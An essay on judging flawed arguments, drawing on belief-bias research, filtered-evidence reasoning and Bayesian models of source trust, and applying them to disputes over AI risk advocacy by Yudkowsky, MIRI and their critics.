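# Flawed arguments and the credibility of those who make them

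## Judging an argument, its conclusion and its author

Suppose an organisation exists to warn people of some danger, and a careful reader finds a clear error in its main argument. The argument is worse than it looked, but it does not immediately follow that the danger is less likely or that the organisation deserves less trust on other subjects. People who find such errors often draw all three conclusions together.

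The problem is old in logic and in ordinary life, and it now arises in disputes over AI risk advocacy, the public argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that people should act to prevent it. Some critics hold that the best-known advocates reason badly and that the public should therefore discount their warnings. Some advocates say much the same of the critics. Both inferences follow the same steps, which are easier to see in a case where nobody has a stake.

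### Validity, soundness and strength

In an invented example, a group of engineers wants a town to drain an old reservoir. They argue that every dam containing a certain kind of gravel develops internal cracks within fifty years, that the town's dam contains that gravel and is fifty years old, and that it therefore has internal cracks. Nobody can inspect the inside of the dam without draining the reservoir first.

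An argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false. The engineers' argument is valid, but a valid argument can have false premises. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. The engineers' argument is not sound, because its first premise is false. The records list twelve older dams with the same gravel, and three of them had no cracks at fifty years.

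The engineers can fall back on the weaker premise that nine of the twelve dams had cracked. The new argument is not valid, since the town's dam might have no cracks even if the premise is true. It is still a good argument, because a reader who had put the chance of cracks at 10 per cent, going by dams in general, might now put it near 75 per cent. Argument strength is how much an argument, taken at face value, should raise the probability of its conclusion. Nearly all arguments about policy, science and the future can be strong without being valid, so a critic who complains that one falls short of proof has said very little about it.

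A flawed argument may have a false premise, an invalid step, an objection that its author ignored, or a conclusion stated with more confidence than the premises support. The engineers' first version had a false premise. If they had cited nine dams out of twelve and called the cracks certain, the flaw would have been overconfidence. The town should probably drain the reservoir in either case.

### Three separate judgements

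The reader of the engineers' report has to judge whether the argument works, whether the dam has cracks, and whether the engineers are a reliable source. Source reliability is how closely a source's claims match the truth, and it depends on competence and honesty.

The three sound dams may be missing from the report because an assistant left out a page of the table, because the engineers did not know the literature on their own subject, or because they knew about the dams and kept quiet. The gap in the argument and the state of the concrete are the same in each case. But the reason for the omission affects how a reader should treat the engineers' next report, about a bridge.

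If an argument is sound, its conclusion is true, but an unsound argument can have a true conclusion too. Inferring that a conclusion is false because an argument for it fails is called the "fallacy fallacy", or argument from fallacy. A reader who moved from 10 per cent to 75 per cent because of the twelve dams, and then learned that the records were worthless, should go back to about 10 per cent. Going to zero would treat the argument's failure as proof that the conclusion is false. However, if the engineers had every chance to find something better and could not, their failure may itself be evidence against the conclusion. How far a reader's confidence should fall depends on how much of it rested on that one argument. Someone who had no other reason to worry about the dam should return to their original estimate, and that large change of mind would not be a fallacy.

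Galileo's argument from the tides is a real example of this. He wanted a physical proof that the Earth moves, and in his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) he argued that the tides provided one. The Earth spins once a day and travels round the Sun once a year. On the side facing away from the Sun, the two motions point the same way and their speeds add, but on the side facing the Sun they point opposite ways and partly cancel. Each stretch of sea therefore speeds up and slows down every day. Galileo concluded that this makes the water slosh back and forth in its basin, like water in the hold of a barge that changes speed.

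Galileo's mechanism does not produce the tides. It would give one high tide a day at about the same hour, but most coasts have two, which come about fifty minutes later each day, in step with the Moon. Galileo knew that there were two and attributed the second to the shape and depth of the sea basins. He also criticized Johannes Kepler for thinking the Moon played any part. In 1687 Isaac Newton correctly explained that the tides arise because the Moon, and to a lesser degree the Sun, pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. So Galileo had a wrong mechanism, dismissed a serious objection and claimed much more confidence than his argument justified.

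Galileo's tidal argument was flawed, but the Earth does move. A reader in 1632 who correctly rejected the argument would still have been wrong to conclude that the Earth stands still. Direct evidence of the motion came almost a century later, when James Bradley reported a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars. The flawed argument is also a poor basis for a quick judgement of Galileo, who was sure of it but had correctly described the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus.

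### How the conclusion colours the verdict

A modern reader of the *Dialogue*, by contrast, knows that the Earth moves and so can easily overlook the flaw in the tidal argument. Psychologists call this belief bias: the tendency to accept or reject an argument according to whether one believes its conclusion, whatever the argument's logical merit.

The standard demonstration comes from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic short prose passages, each containing two premises, and asked whether a stated conclusion followed. The students were to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. One passage contained the premises that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. These premises imply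 that some police dogs are not highly trained, although that sounds wrong. The conclusion that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs sounds right but does not follow, because the premises allow for every highly trained dog to be a police dog. Swapping the terms let Evans and colleagues test every combination of validity and believability while keeping the form of the sentences constant. They had other students rate the conclusions beforehand to check their believability.

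They ran the experiment three times, with 24, 64 and 32 students. In the second version, some students saw the premises without the prose, and the third put more stress on the demand for logical necessity. The table gives the percentage of cases in which students accepted the conclusion as following from the premises.

| Argument and conclusion | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
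| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions exactly as often as valid ones, and twice as often as valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions. The effect was weaker in the later experiments but did not disappear. Students answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time or more when logic and belief agreed, but only 27 to 48 per cent of the time when they conflicted. Logic still influenced their answers, since they accepted far more valid than invalid arguments for unbelievable conclusions. But belief influenced their answers at least as much, even though the instructions told them to set it aside. The "unbelievable" conclusions were also only mildly unbelievable, averaging about a point below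 the middle of a seven-point believability scale.

Evans and colleagues also recorded what students said as they worked. Among those who mentioned only the conclusion, 70 per cent rejected valid arguments when the conclusion was unbelievable, compared with 30 per cent of those who worked from the premises to the conclusion. The gap was narrower for invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which 73 per cent of the first group and 54 per cent of the second accepted. Working from the premises seems to help, but students were not assigned a method, and perhaps the better reasoners chose that one.

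People tell valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, although individuals differ, according to a reanalysis of 22 studies with 993 participants (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018, *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*). For decades psychologists had concluded from the results in the table that people reason better when they dislike the conclusion, because dislike makes them check. In the first experiment, the gap between how often people accepted valid and invalid arguments is 38 points for unbelievable conclusions and zero for believable ones. But equal gaps in percentages need not reflect equal differences in ability, and the reanalysis used a statistical model that allows for this. People do still say "valid" more often when they believe the conclusion, so someone who finds fault with an unwelcome argument may simply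 be readier to find fault.

In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) used arguments closer to a campaign group's case for a policy than syllogisms about police dogs are. They asked 152 Americans how far they believed eight political claims, on subjects such as abortion, fracking and gun control, and then had them rate a 75-word argument about each claim on a six-point scale. Some arguments offered good evidence, some had a statement for the opposite side in the middle, and some relied on a public figure's endorsement. On average, participants rated the good arguments 0.79 points above the inconsistent ones, and the inconsistent ones 0.66 above the appeals to authority, so they did notice quality. Belief made a larger difference at the extremes. Ratings of the same argument differed by about 1.95 points between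 participants at opposite ends of the belief scale, compared with 1.45 between the best and worst types of argument.

That comparison is between the largest possible difference in belief and the largest difference in quality. One step on the belief scale went with a difference of only about a third of a point in the rating, so two people mildly on either side of a question would differ in their ratings by less than the gap between a good argument and an inconsistent one. Deans-Browne and Singmann report the same pattern from three experiments in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, though the third has the same design as the 2024 study and may not be independent of it. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found it again among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration. Even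 trained readers, such as reviewers of scientific papers, have rated a study's methods by its results.

Not all of this is irrational. If a valid argument has a very improbable conclusion, its premises cannot all be probable, so a reader who finds the conclusion absurd has good reason to look for a bad premise. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* makes a version of this point. It argues against the assumption that people are either logical or biased by their beliefs, which theories of reasoning with degrees of belief do not need. This defence works well for the political arguments, where participants were free to doubt the premises. It works much less well for the students in Plymouth, whose instructions ruled out such doubts, and it does not justify accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true.

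### Why readers judge sources at all

If a conclusion can affect how people judge the argument for it, the author's reputation might too. The evidence is limited and mixed. Grežo (2024), in *Belief vs. Logic*, showed 404 Slovak adults twelve syllogisms, presented as a speaker's arguments in a debate on racism. Some participants read that the speaker was an ethnologist with a doctorate, others that he was unemployed and sat on the board of a xenophobic organisation. Belief bias appeared in every group, and the speaker's standing did not affect it. Of three earlier studies, one found no effect of the source, one found a small effect, and one found an effect only among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking.

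Grežo's result is narrower than it sounds. He took the gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments and measured how much it differed between believable and unbelievable conclusions. If an expert's name had made people more willing to accept every syllogism by the same amount, this difference would not have changed. Grežo also notes that many studies of informal argument have found that people give more credit to sources they trust.

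One objection is that an argument should be judged only on its premises and steps, and that attacking the speaker instead is the ad hominem fallacy. This is right when the reader can check every premise. A proof in geometry is no worse for coming from a liar. But the engineers' argument about the dam relies on a claim about the gravel and a table of twelve other dams, and most of the townspeople cannot check either. They have to treat these premises as testimony, which is only as reliable as the engineers who give it.

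A legislator with one afternoon to spend on a subject also lacks the time to work through the literature, and will in practice rely on somebody. Deference means becoming more confident in a claim because a source believes it, without checking the reasons. Everyone defers about most things and can choose only whom to defer to. Grežo describes a theory by the psychologist Arie Kruglanski that people search for evidence until they find an expert they trust, and then stop. This is efficient if they chose the expert well.

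Many decisions are also mainly about people. A donor who funds the engineers is paying for their judgement over the next ten years, on questions nobody has thought of yet, rather than for the single claim that the dam has cracks. The quality of their past arguments is some of the best evidence of how good that judgement will be. The same is true for a minister appointing an adviser or an editor deciding whom to interview.

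### The main actors in AI risk advocacy

Donors and officials have had to make such decisions about a fairly small circle of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher without a university degree, and so an outsider, meaning someone who makes claims in a field without its training, posts or publication record. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to bring about advanced AI sooner. Within a few years he had come to think that such a system would probably be disastrous unless its designers first learned how to give it the right goals. The institute took up that problem, and in 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Its central claim is now that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like present methods to build an AI far more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's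 president, argued this in a 2025 book.

LessWrong, which Yudkowsky helped to start in 2009, is an online forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. Many of its early members came for his long series of essays on how to think. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, published his critique of the Singularity Institute there in 2012. GiveWell belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to rank AI among the world's most important problems, and the movement's donors have paid for much of the research on it. The three groups share members, money and a way of talking, and outsiders often treat them as one, but their views differ a good deal. Plenty of effective altruists think Yudkowsky is far too confident, and an error in one of his essays is not necessarily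 one they share.

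## When a weak argument counts against its own conclusion

A reader who finds that an argument fails should normally return to their earlier estimate of how likely its conclusion is, but sometimes they should go lower. Suppose engineers who want the town to drain its reservoir spend a year in the archives, then report only that the dam is old and that old dams sometimes crack. Both statements are true, and both slightly raise the probability that this dam is cracked. A councillor might still end up less worried, reasoning that the engineers would have mentioned anything worse if they had found it.

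The councillor's inference has four premises:

1. The engineers want to persuade the town.
2. They know the best arguments there are.
3. They would use the best arguments they know.
4. The argument they gave is weak.

If all four are true, stronger arguments probably do not exist. To infer that the dam is probably not cracked, we also need the premise, which people tend to leave out, that stronger arguments probably would exist if it were. Cracks that let water through would show up in seepage records, so a fruitless year in the archives is reassuring about those, but not about cracks deep inside the dam that leave no written record.

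### Filtered evidence

The engineers' report is filtered evidence, meaning evidence selected by someone who wants the audience to reach a particular conclusion. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* illustrates the problem with a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer says only true things but can leave others out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. If the buyer takes every such sign at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the buyer believe anything.

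Yudkowsky answers that the buyer should consider how this seller came to say this particular thing. In his example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal prior probability. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. It is 89 per cent if the speaker chose those three flips before seeing them. It is 59 per cent if the speaker wants the listener to believe the coin favours heads, and always names exactly three heads when there are at least three. It is 6 per cent if the speaker always names every head, because the other seven flips must then have been tails.

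These answers differ because the report has a different likelihood ratio in each case. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observation supports the hypothesis if the ratio is above one and counts against it if the ratio is below one. Here the ratios are 8, about 1.4 and one-sixteenth.

*Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of informal notes on the writer Gwern's website, gives an example closer to real argument. Each argument for a claim has a quality score. The scores average 1.05 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 either way. A speaker has ten arguments and presents the best four, which score between 1.07 and 1.10. All four are better than the average argument for a true claim, and taken alone they favour the claim by a factor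 of about 2.3. But the other six must all score below 1.07, which is much more likely if the claim is false. The overall likelihood ratio is 0.40, so the four good arguments count against the claim. If the speaker had only six arguments and left out two, the same four would count slightly in favour, with a ratio of 1.29. The listener therefore needs some idea of how many arguments the speaker chose from.

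This reasoning is easy to abuse, and Yudkowsky warns in the same essay against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who already follows a dispute probably knows their own side's best points. They have no reason to infer from an opponent's argument that there are further points for their own side, and for them the blue stamp is still evidence. Suspicion makes most sense for someone who is new to a subject and has heard only one side.

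### Faint praise and the Stick Contest

Experiments show that mildly favourable evidence can lower belief in the claim it supports, but not always because people are thinking about the speaker. The psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman named this the weak evidence effect. According to Brown University (2011), where they worked, they asked people how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. Some participants first read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buying such a car. These participants gave lower estimates than people who read nothing about the bill, even though a separate group rated the tax credit as evidence in favour.

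Two of the five experiments used real money. Participants chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if, for example, Republicans won the House in 2010. Those who had read that one Republican candidate in a close race had won an endorsement were less willing to bet. Scharfenberg (2011) reported in *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* that 98 people took part in the election experiment about a month before the vote.

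Fernbach and Sloman think that people fix on whatever cause somebody mentions and neglect the others. Someone who hears about an endorsement thinks about endorsements instead of the better reason they would have come up with on their own. If that is right, the effect is simply a mistake. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, readers defended the participants, arguing that people who make a claim usually give their best evidence for it. This is plausible for the endorsement but less so for another of the bets, on whether milk would spoil, where the weak evidence was a half-hour power cut to the fridge.

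A letter of reference is a cleaner case, because everyone knows what its writer is trying to do. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave 95 Cardiff students a fictional university application from James Driver, who wanted to study mathematics. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether he should get a place, read a reference, and rated him again. Some read only that James was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". The ratings fell when this came from his mathematics teacher, but did not reliably change when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. The same remark raised the ratings when the teacher had first described James as sharp and clever.

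Harris and colleagues explain the fall as an inference from silence. A passenger who does not find Oxford on a railway timetable can conclude that the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. References are less complete, but silence about James's mathematics still counts against him if a teacher would be more likely to keep quiet about a weak pupil than about an able one. A tutor who knows nothing about his mathematics would not mention it whether he was weak or able, so that tutor's silence would not count against him. Bhui and Gershman write in *Paradoxical Effects of Persuasive Messages* that the same three psychologists again treated the inference as rational in a later, 2013 version of the work.

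The 2009 experiment is better evidence that faint praise hurts than of why it hurts. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was only just significant on a one-tailed test. Of the 62 students who had read only the weak reference and estimated how likely silence was, 58 gave estimates that made silence a bad sign. Those 58 included most of the students who had read the tutor's letter, even though the fall in that group was not reliable.

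In *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested directly whether the effect depends on what people expect of the speaker. In their Stick Contest, two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but the judge cannot. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides the sticks average more than five inches, and the other if the judge decides they average less. Each may show the judge one stick.

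Suppose a contestant shows a judge one of five sticks to argue that their average length is more than five inches, and that all lengths from one to nine inches are equally likely. A six-inch stick is a weak argument for this claim. If the contestant picked it at random, the judge should expect the other four to average five inches, so the best guess for the average of all five is 5.2 inches. If the contestant picked the longest stick, the other four are all shorter than six inches, and the best guess falls to 4.0 inches. The longest stick would have to be more than about 7.7 inches long to support the claim.

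The 723 usable participants first looked at an example set of sticks and predicted which one each contestant would show. Then they acted as judges and marked their belief on a slider after seeing one stick. Of the participants, 67 per cent had predicted that contestants would show their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak stick, their average belief in the contestant's claim was 34.7, where 50 was neutral, so the evidence backfired. Among the other 33 per cent, the average was 50.1, so the weak stick made no difference.

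Barnett and colleagues describe the suspicious listener with this formula:

$$P_L(w \mid u, w^*, \beta) \propto P_S(u \mid w, w^*, \beta)\,P(w)$$

Here *w* is a possible set of sticks, *u* is the stick the speaker shows, *w\** is the verdict the speaker wants, and β is how strongly the listener thinks the speaker is trying to persuade. *P(w)* is the probability the listener gave that set beforehand. *P<sub>S</sub>* is the chance that a speaker with that set and that aim would show that stick. The listener multiplies the two for every possible set and rescales the results so that they add to one. When β is zero, the speaker is equally likely to show any stick, and the listener takes the one shown at face value. As β grows, a speaker who has a nine-inch stick becomes very unlikely to show a six-inch one, so a listener who sees a six-inch stick stops believing that the set includes a nine-inch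 one.

This model fitted the judgements best when it treated the two groups of participants differently, but it scored only about three points better than a model in which people mark down any evidence below some minimum strength, and each score had a standard error of about nine. Barnett and colleagues also measured people's expectations rather than changing them, so the participants who expected weaker sticks may have differed in some other way, such as how much attention they paid. However, the attention checks and the reasons people gave suggest that most had thought about the task.

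### The premises in real advocacy

The Stick Contest guarantees three things that real debates don't: contestants see every stick, everyone agrees on how long each stick is, and the contestants themselves choose what the judge sees.

Authors who write for a mass audience may not use their strongest arguments. Someone with 800 words in a newspaper will choose an argument its readers can follow and remember, which may be an analogy that specialists find weak. The intended readers can fairly safely count a weak argument against its conclusion, because they can assume the author was trying to convince people like them. This is much less safe for an expert reading the same article. But the expert can look for a technical version of the argument, and if that is equally weak, it is reasonable to count the weakness against the conclusion.

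Journalists choose many of the arguments that the public hears. A researcher may talk to a reporter for an hour and find only the most alarming sentence in print. Opponents also choose which arguments to publicise, and Sloman suggested that emphasising the other side's weakest argument might be a way to undermine its position. A reader who knows that a critic chose the argument should reverse the stick calculation. If a hostile contestant shows the shortest of the five sticks and it is six inches long, all five are at least six inches long. Similarly, if opponents pick a position's worst argument and it is fairly good, that counts in the position's favour.

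The worst of a movement's many speakers often get the most attention. Yudkowsky's *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, also from 2007, points out that even the strongest idea attracts weak advocates. If each of 200 advocates has a 2 per cent chance of publishing something absurd in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 98 per cent, whether or not the movement is right. Yudkowsky's later article with the same title uses the example of flying saucers. Plenty of embarrassing people believe in them, but this is evidence against aliens only if there would be fewer such believers in a world where aliens existed.

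This warning is consistent with what he says about filtered evidence. In both essays, the weight of a bad argument depends on whether the speaker would have argued better if the claim were true. A crank would argue badly either way, so a crank's bad argument has a likelihood ratio of about one and should leave the listener's confidence in the claim roughly unchanged.

*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a LessWrong post, qualifies the warning with a story about two Mormon archaeologists. One claims to have evidence that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines. The claims sound about equally unlikely, but the post argues that the second deserves more attention, because Mormons have a religious motive for believing the first. On this view, knowing that people have a motive to assert something can cancel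 the support their assertion would have given, but it cannot make the claim less likely than it was before they asserted it. One commenter disagreed in part, saying that if many people have searched hard for evidence and found very little, the evidence probably does not exist. This is the councillor's inference, applied to a movement instead of a group of engineers. To make it, a reader needs the best argument the movement has found after a long search, so the movement's worst argument is irrelevant.

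Allies who make weak arguments may still reduce support for a movement. In one experiment in *The paradox of argument strength*, the average attitude score was 3.75 among people who read a strong argument for building a railway, 3.47 among those who read the same argument along with three weak ones, and 2.70 among those who read only the weak ones. Readers seem to have averaged the arguments instead of adding them up. The evidence is mixed, though. In another experiment in the same paper, the weak arguments added to the effect of the strong one, just as the remark about punctuality helped James once his teacher had praised his mathematics.

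### The inference from an unconvincing book

A book seems to meet the premises better than an interview, because its authors have plenty of space and choose every word. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which some reviewers praised and others attacked. One blogger was unpersuaded, and in a LessWrong discussion of the blogger's response, a commenter argued that a whole book's failure to convince is evidence against its thesis. Authors naturally collect the best arguments for their position. Someone who still finds the evidence poor after reading the foremost expert's book has therefore learned a good deal more than someone who finds it poor after little research.

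A defender of the book replied that "the evidence isn't convincing" is a criticism of the arguments, and not by itself a reason to think the thesis false. Suppose that, before telescopes, someone had claimed that other planets have moons and had given a convoluted philosophical argument for it. A listener who rejected the argument should have kept roughly the opinion they had before. If they didn't believe in the moons, the accurate reason would have been that the idea seemed improbable to begin with. The claim was true, but nobody could have expected good evidence for it at the time.

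The defender accepted that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis that predicts plenty of it. If the thesis were that AI will *obviously* kill everyone, the present lack of consensus would be a strong reason to reject it. An unconvincing book counts against its thesis only if someone could have written a convincing one were the thesis true, and the councillor left out that premise.

The commenter is right about the direction of the change. If a reader would have become more confident in the thesis on finding the book convincing, they must become at least slightly less confident on finding it unconvincing. Otherwise they could predict, before opening the book, that it would on average make them more confident, and they should already have raised their estimate. But the fall can be very small. Suppose a reader gives the thesis a 20 per cent chance and thinks a book like this would fail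 to convince them 95 per cent of the time if the thesis were false. They might think it would still fail 80 per cent of the time if the thesis were true, because it is hard to prove anything about machines that do not exist yet. In that case, finding the book unconvincing should lower their estimate from 20 per cent to about 17. If they thought a book defending a true thesis would fail only 30 per cent of the time, their estimate should fall to about 7 per cent.

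The defender preferred something like the higher figure because the book is a short introduction for the general public, and no single book on a wild and controversial subject should leave a non-expert extremely confident. The defender doubted that the book was meant to establish the claim in its title, and thought its purpose was to make people take the risk seriously. The commenter asked why, in that case, it had such a title. That objection is fair and bears on how far to trust the authors' confidence elsewhere, but it does not show that a short popular book contains the best arguments for its thesis.

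Readers who found the book thin can also check whether better arguments exist, because Yudkowsky and Soares have made the case at greater length elsewhere. Someone who has already read the longer versions should hardly change their mind because a shorter one failed to impress them. A reader who finds no good case that everyone would die may find a good case for a 10 per cent chance of it, which would still be alarming.

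### Bad objections and who stays to argue

The same inference can work in favour of a position. If capable people want to refute it and come up only with bad objections, perhaps there are no good ones. Raemon, a LessWrong member, described changing his mind about AI risk partly for this reason in a comment on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025). At first the arguments seemed complicated enough that clever people might have convinced him of something false. Over four years he read the replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and the critics did not seem to him to understand or address the main points. He added that he had since seen critics who addressed most of them, though none had persuaded him that AI was not extremely risky.

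The premises usually hold less well for critics than for advocates. Someone who has worked on a subject for twenty years has probably found its best arguments, but someone who thinks the subject is silly may have spent only an afternoon on it, and would then produce bad objections whether the position was true or false. Hanson is a better test because he had debated Yudkowsky at length. But the inference then depends on Raemon's judgement that Hanson missed the point, and people judge arguments more harshly when they dislike the conclusion.

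The people who stay to argue are also a biased sample, as the economist Philip Trammell explained in a blog post that Noosphere89 quoted at length. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and how compelling each person finds them depends on the arguments' true strength plus some random error. Those who are unimpressed leave, while the rest raise their remaining objections and hear a second round, and so on. If 1,000 people start and 40 per cent of those remaining find each round good enough to continue, about ten are left after five rounds, all of whom find the case compelling. They can truthfully say that everyone who heard all the arguments came to agree. But the other 990 never heard the later rounds, and Trammell argues that most of them might have remained unpersuaded if they had.

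Trammell thinks the effect is worse when the argument is a long chain of steps that each seem plausible. If an argument has ten steps and 80 per cent of people accept each one, independently of the others, only about 11 per cent accept all ten. Sceptics reject different steps, so believers can look at each objection in turn and find, correctly, that four in five people disagree with it, even though nearly nine in ten reject the argument as a whole.

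In an exchange that Noosphere89 also quoted, a writer called 1a3orn added that a group may face fewer good objections if its early material is bad. Some advance-fee fraudsters are said to make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Similarly, a movement with an abrasive leader or a few silly doctrines may drive away careful critics, even if no one intends this. Its members may then notice that nobody has refuted its other doctrines.

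Raemon replied that the critics he had in mind had engaged with the arguments, but badly. Noosphere89 agreed that this is some evidence for the arguments, but thought it could only ever be weak evidence because selection is so strong and so hard to remove. That seems right for self-selected critics. Selection also affects the critics' own circles. People who find the first dismissal of AI risk convincing stop reading, and if they then talk mostly to others who stopped at the same point, they will seldom meet a good defence of that dismissal either.

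Trammell's comparison group is people chosen at random and made to hear every argument. A funder could partly reproduce this by paying capable sceptics to work through the whole case and write down where they stopped agreeing. If their objections were still bad, they would be much better evidence for the position than the same objections from people who had stopped listening after the first round of arguments.

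## How far a flawed argument should lower trust in its author

The engineers who wanted the town to drain its reservoir left three sound dams out of their table. A year later they report that the town's bridge has a hidden fault. Nobody on the council can check this, so the councillors have to decide how much to trust the engineers. The mistake about the dams should lower their trust, but how far depends on what unreliable sources are like and how often reliable ones make the same mistake.

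### Two models of an unreliable source

In *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann model a listener who does not know which of two kinds of source is speaking. Truth-tellers always report the truth, while randomisers toss a coin to decide whether to affirm or deny a claim. When the listener hears a claim, they revise both the probability that it is true and the probability that the source is a truth-teller. "Trust" below means the probability that the source is reliable.

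In Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model, a source can be wrong more often than chance. The listener spreads probability over every degree of reliability, from always right, through random, to always wrong. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, call sources near the bottom of this range "anti-reliable". Their example is a used-car dealer whose praise for one car over a second is a reason to prefer the second.

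In both models, an improbable claim lowers trust in the person who makes it. If someone says that the Earth is flat, a listener trusts them a good deal less and considers a flat Earth very slightly more probable.

### One error, worked through

Suppose a councillor's trust in the engineers starts at 0.6. Competent engineers would overlook well-known records in 10 per cent of their reports, and incompetent ones in 40 per cent. For simplicity, the competent engineers' conclusions are always true even when their arguments are flawed, as Galileo's was about the Earth. After finding the error, the councillor's trust should be

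$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.06}{0.22} \approx 0.27$$

Before the engineers mentioned the bridge, the councillor gave a hidden fault a probability of 0.2. If the bridge has a fault, reliable engineers will certainly report it, and unreliable ones will report it half the time. If the bridge is sound, only unreliable engineers will report a fault, again half the time. When trust is *t*, the likelihood ratio of their report is therefore

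$$\frac{t + (1-t)/2}{(1-t)/2} = \frac{1+t}{1-t}$$

With trust at 0.6, the ratio is 4, and the engineers' report would have raised the probability of a fault from 0.2 to 0.50. With trust at 0.27, the ratio is 1.75, and the report raises the probability from 0.2 to about 0.30. One error has removed about two-thirds of the report's effect.

The claim about the bridge lowers trust further, because a fault was unlikely to begin with. Hearing it would lower trust from 0.6 to about 0.38 for a councillor who didn't know about the dam error, and from 0.27 to 0.13 for one who did. The order makes no difference, so a councillor who accepted the warning about the bridge first and discovered the dam error afterwards should also end with trust at 0.13 and the probability of a fault at 0.30. In practice, this means reconsidering what one has already accepted on the source's word, which is easy to forget.

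Losing trust in a source removes support for its claim but does not count against the claim. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the probability of a fault never drops below 0.2, however far trust falls. At zero trust the likelihood ratio is one, so the councillor can treat the report as if the engineers had said nothing.

In Olsson and Angere's model, a report can lower the probability of the claim it makes. In a simplified version, a source is always right, always wrong or random. Suppose the councillor now thinks there is a 27 per cent chance that the engineers are always right, a 40 per cent chance that they are always wrong and a 33 per cent chance that they answer at random. They would then be more likely to report a fault in a sound bridge than in a faulty one, so their report of a fault should lower its probability from 0.2 to about 0.16. In this version, a report counts against its own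 claim whenever the source is more likely to be always wrong than always right.

A flawed argument seldom justifies believing the opposite of what its author says. To be consistently wrong on yes-or-no questions, a source has to have information about the facts and get them backwards, like a dealer who knows which car is bad and recommends it. Engineers who missed part of the literature have no such knowledge. A councillor who decides that the bridge must be sound because these engineers call it faulty is treating their ignorance as a reliable signal.

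### What kind of error it was

*A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) measures an argument's strength by its likelihood ratio. What an error shows about its author can be measured the same way, by dividing how often a reliable source makes the error by how often an unreliable one does. In the dam example, the rates were 10 and 40 per cent, which gave a ratio of one-quarter. Rates of 2 and 8 per cent would have given the same result.

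The table applies this to six kinds of error. In every row, trust in the author starts at 0.6 and confidence in the uncheckable claim starts at 0.2. The error rates are invented, so the order of the rows is easier to defend than the exact figures.

| Error | Rate among reliable sources | Rate among unreliable sources | Likelihood ratio | Trust afterwards | Claim after the source's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
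| Error common among good researchers | 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Slip, such as a miscopied figure | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Overstated conclusion | 25% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Ignorance of well-known records | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Error repeated after correction | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Deliberate falsehood | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

How badly an error damages an argument is a poor guide to how much it should lower trust in the person who made it. Many good researchers have treated the absence of a statistically significant effect as evidence that there is no effect. This mistake can ruin a paper, but it is very weak evidence that the researcher is bad. A miscopied figure can also ruin a calculation, and careful people miscopy figures nearly as often as careless ones.

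An overstated conclusion is harder to interpret, because how often reliable sources overstate depends on where they are writing. Many competent scientists let a press release overstate their results, but fewer do so in the technical paper. Overstatement is mainly a reason to distrust a source's confidence, so a reader can reasonably keep accepting the facts it reports while reading its "certainly" as "probably".

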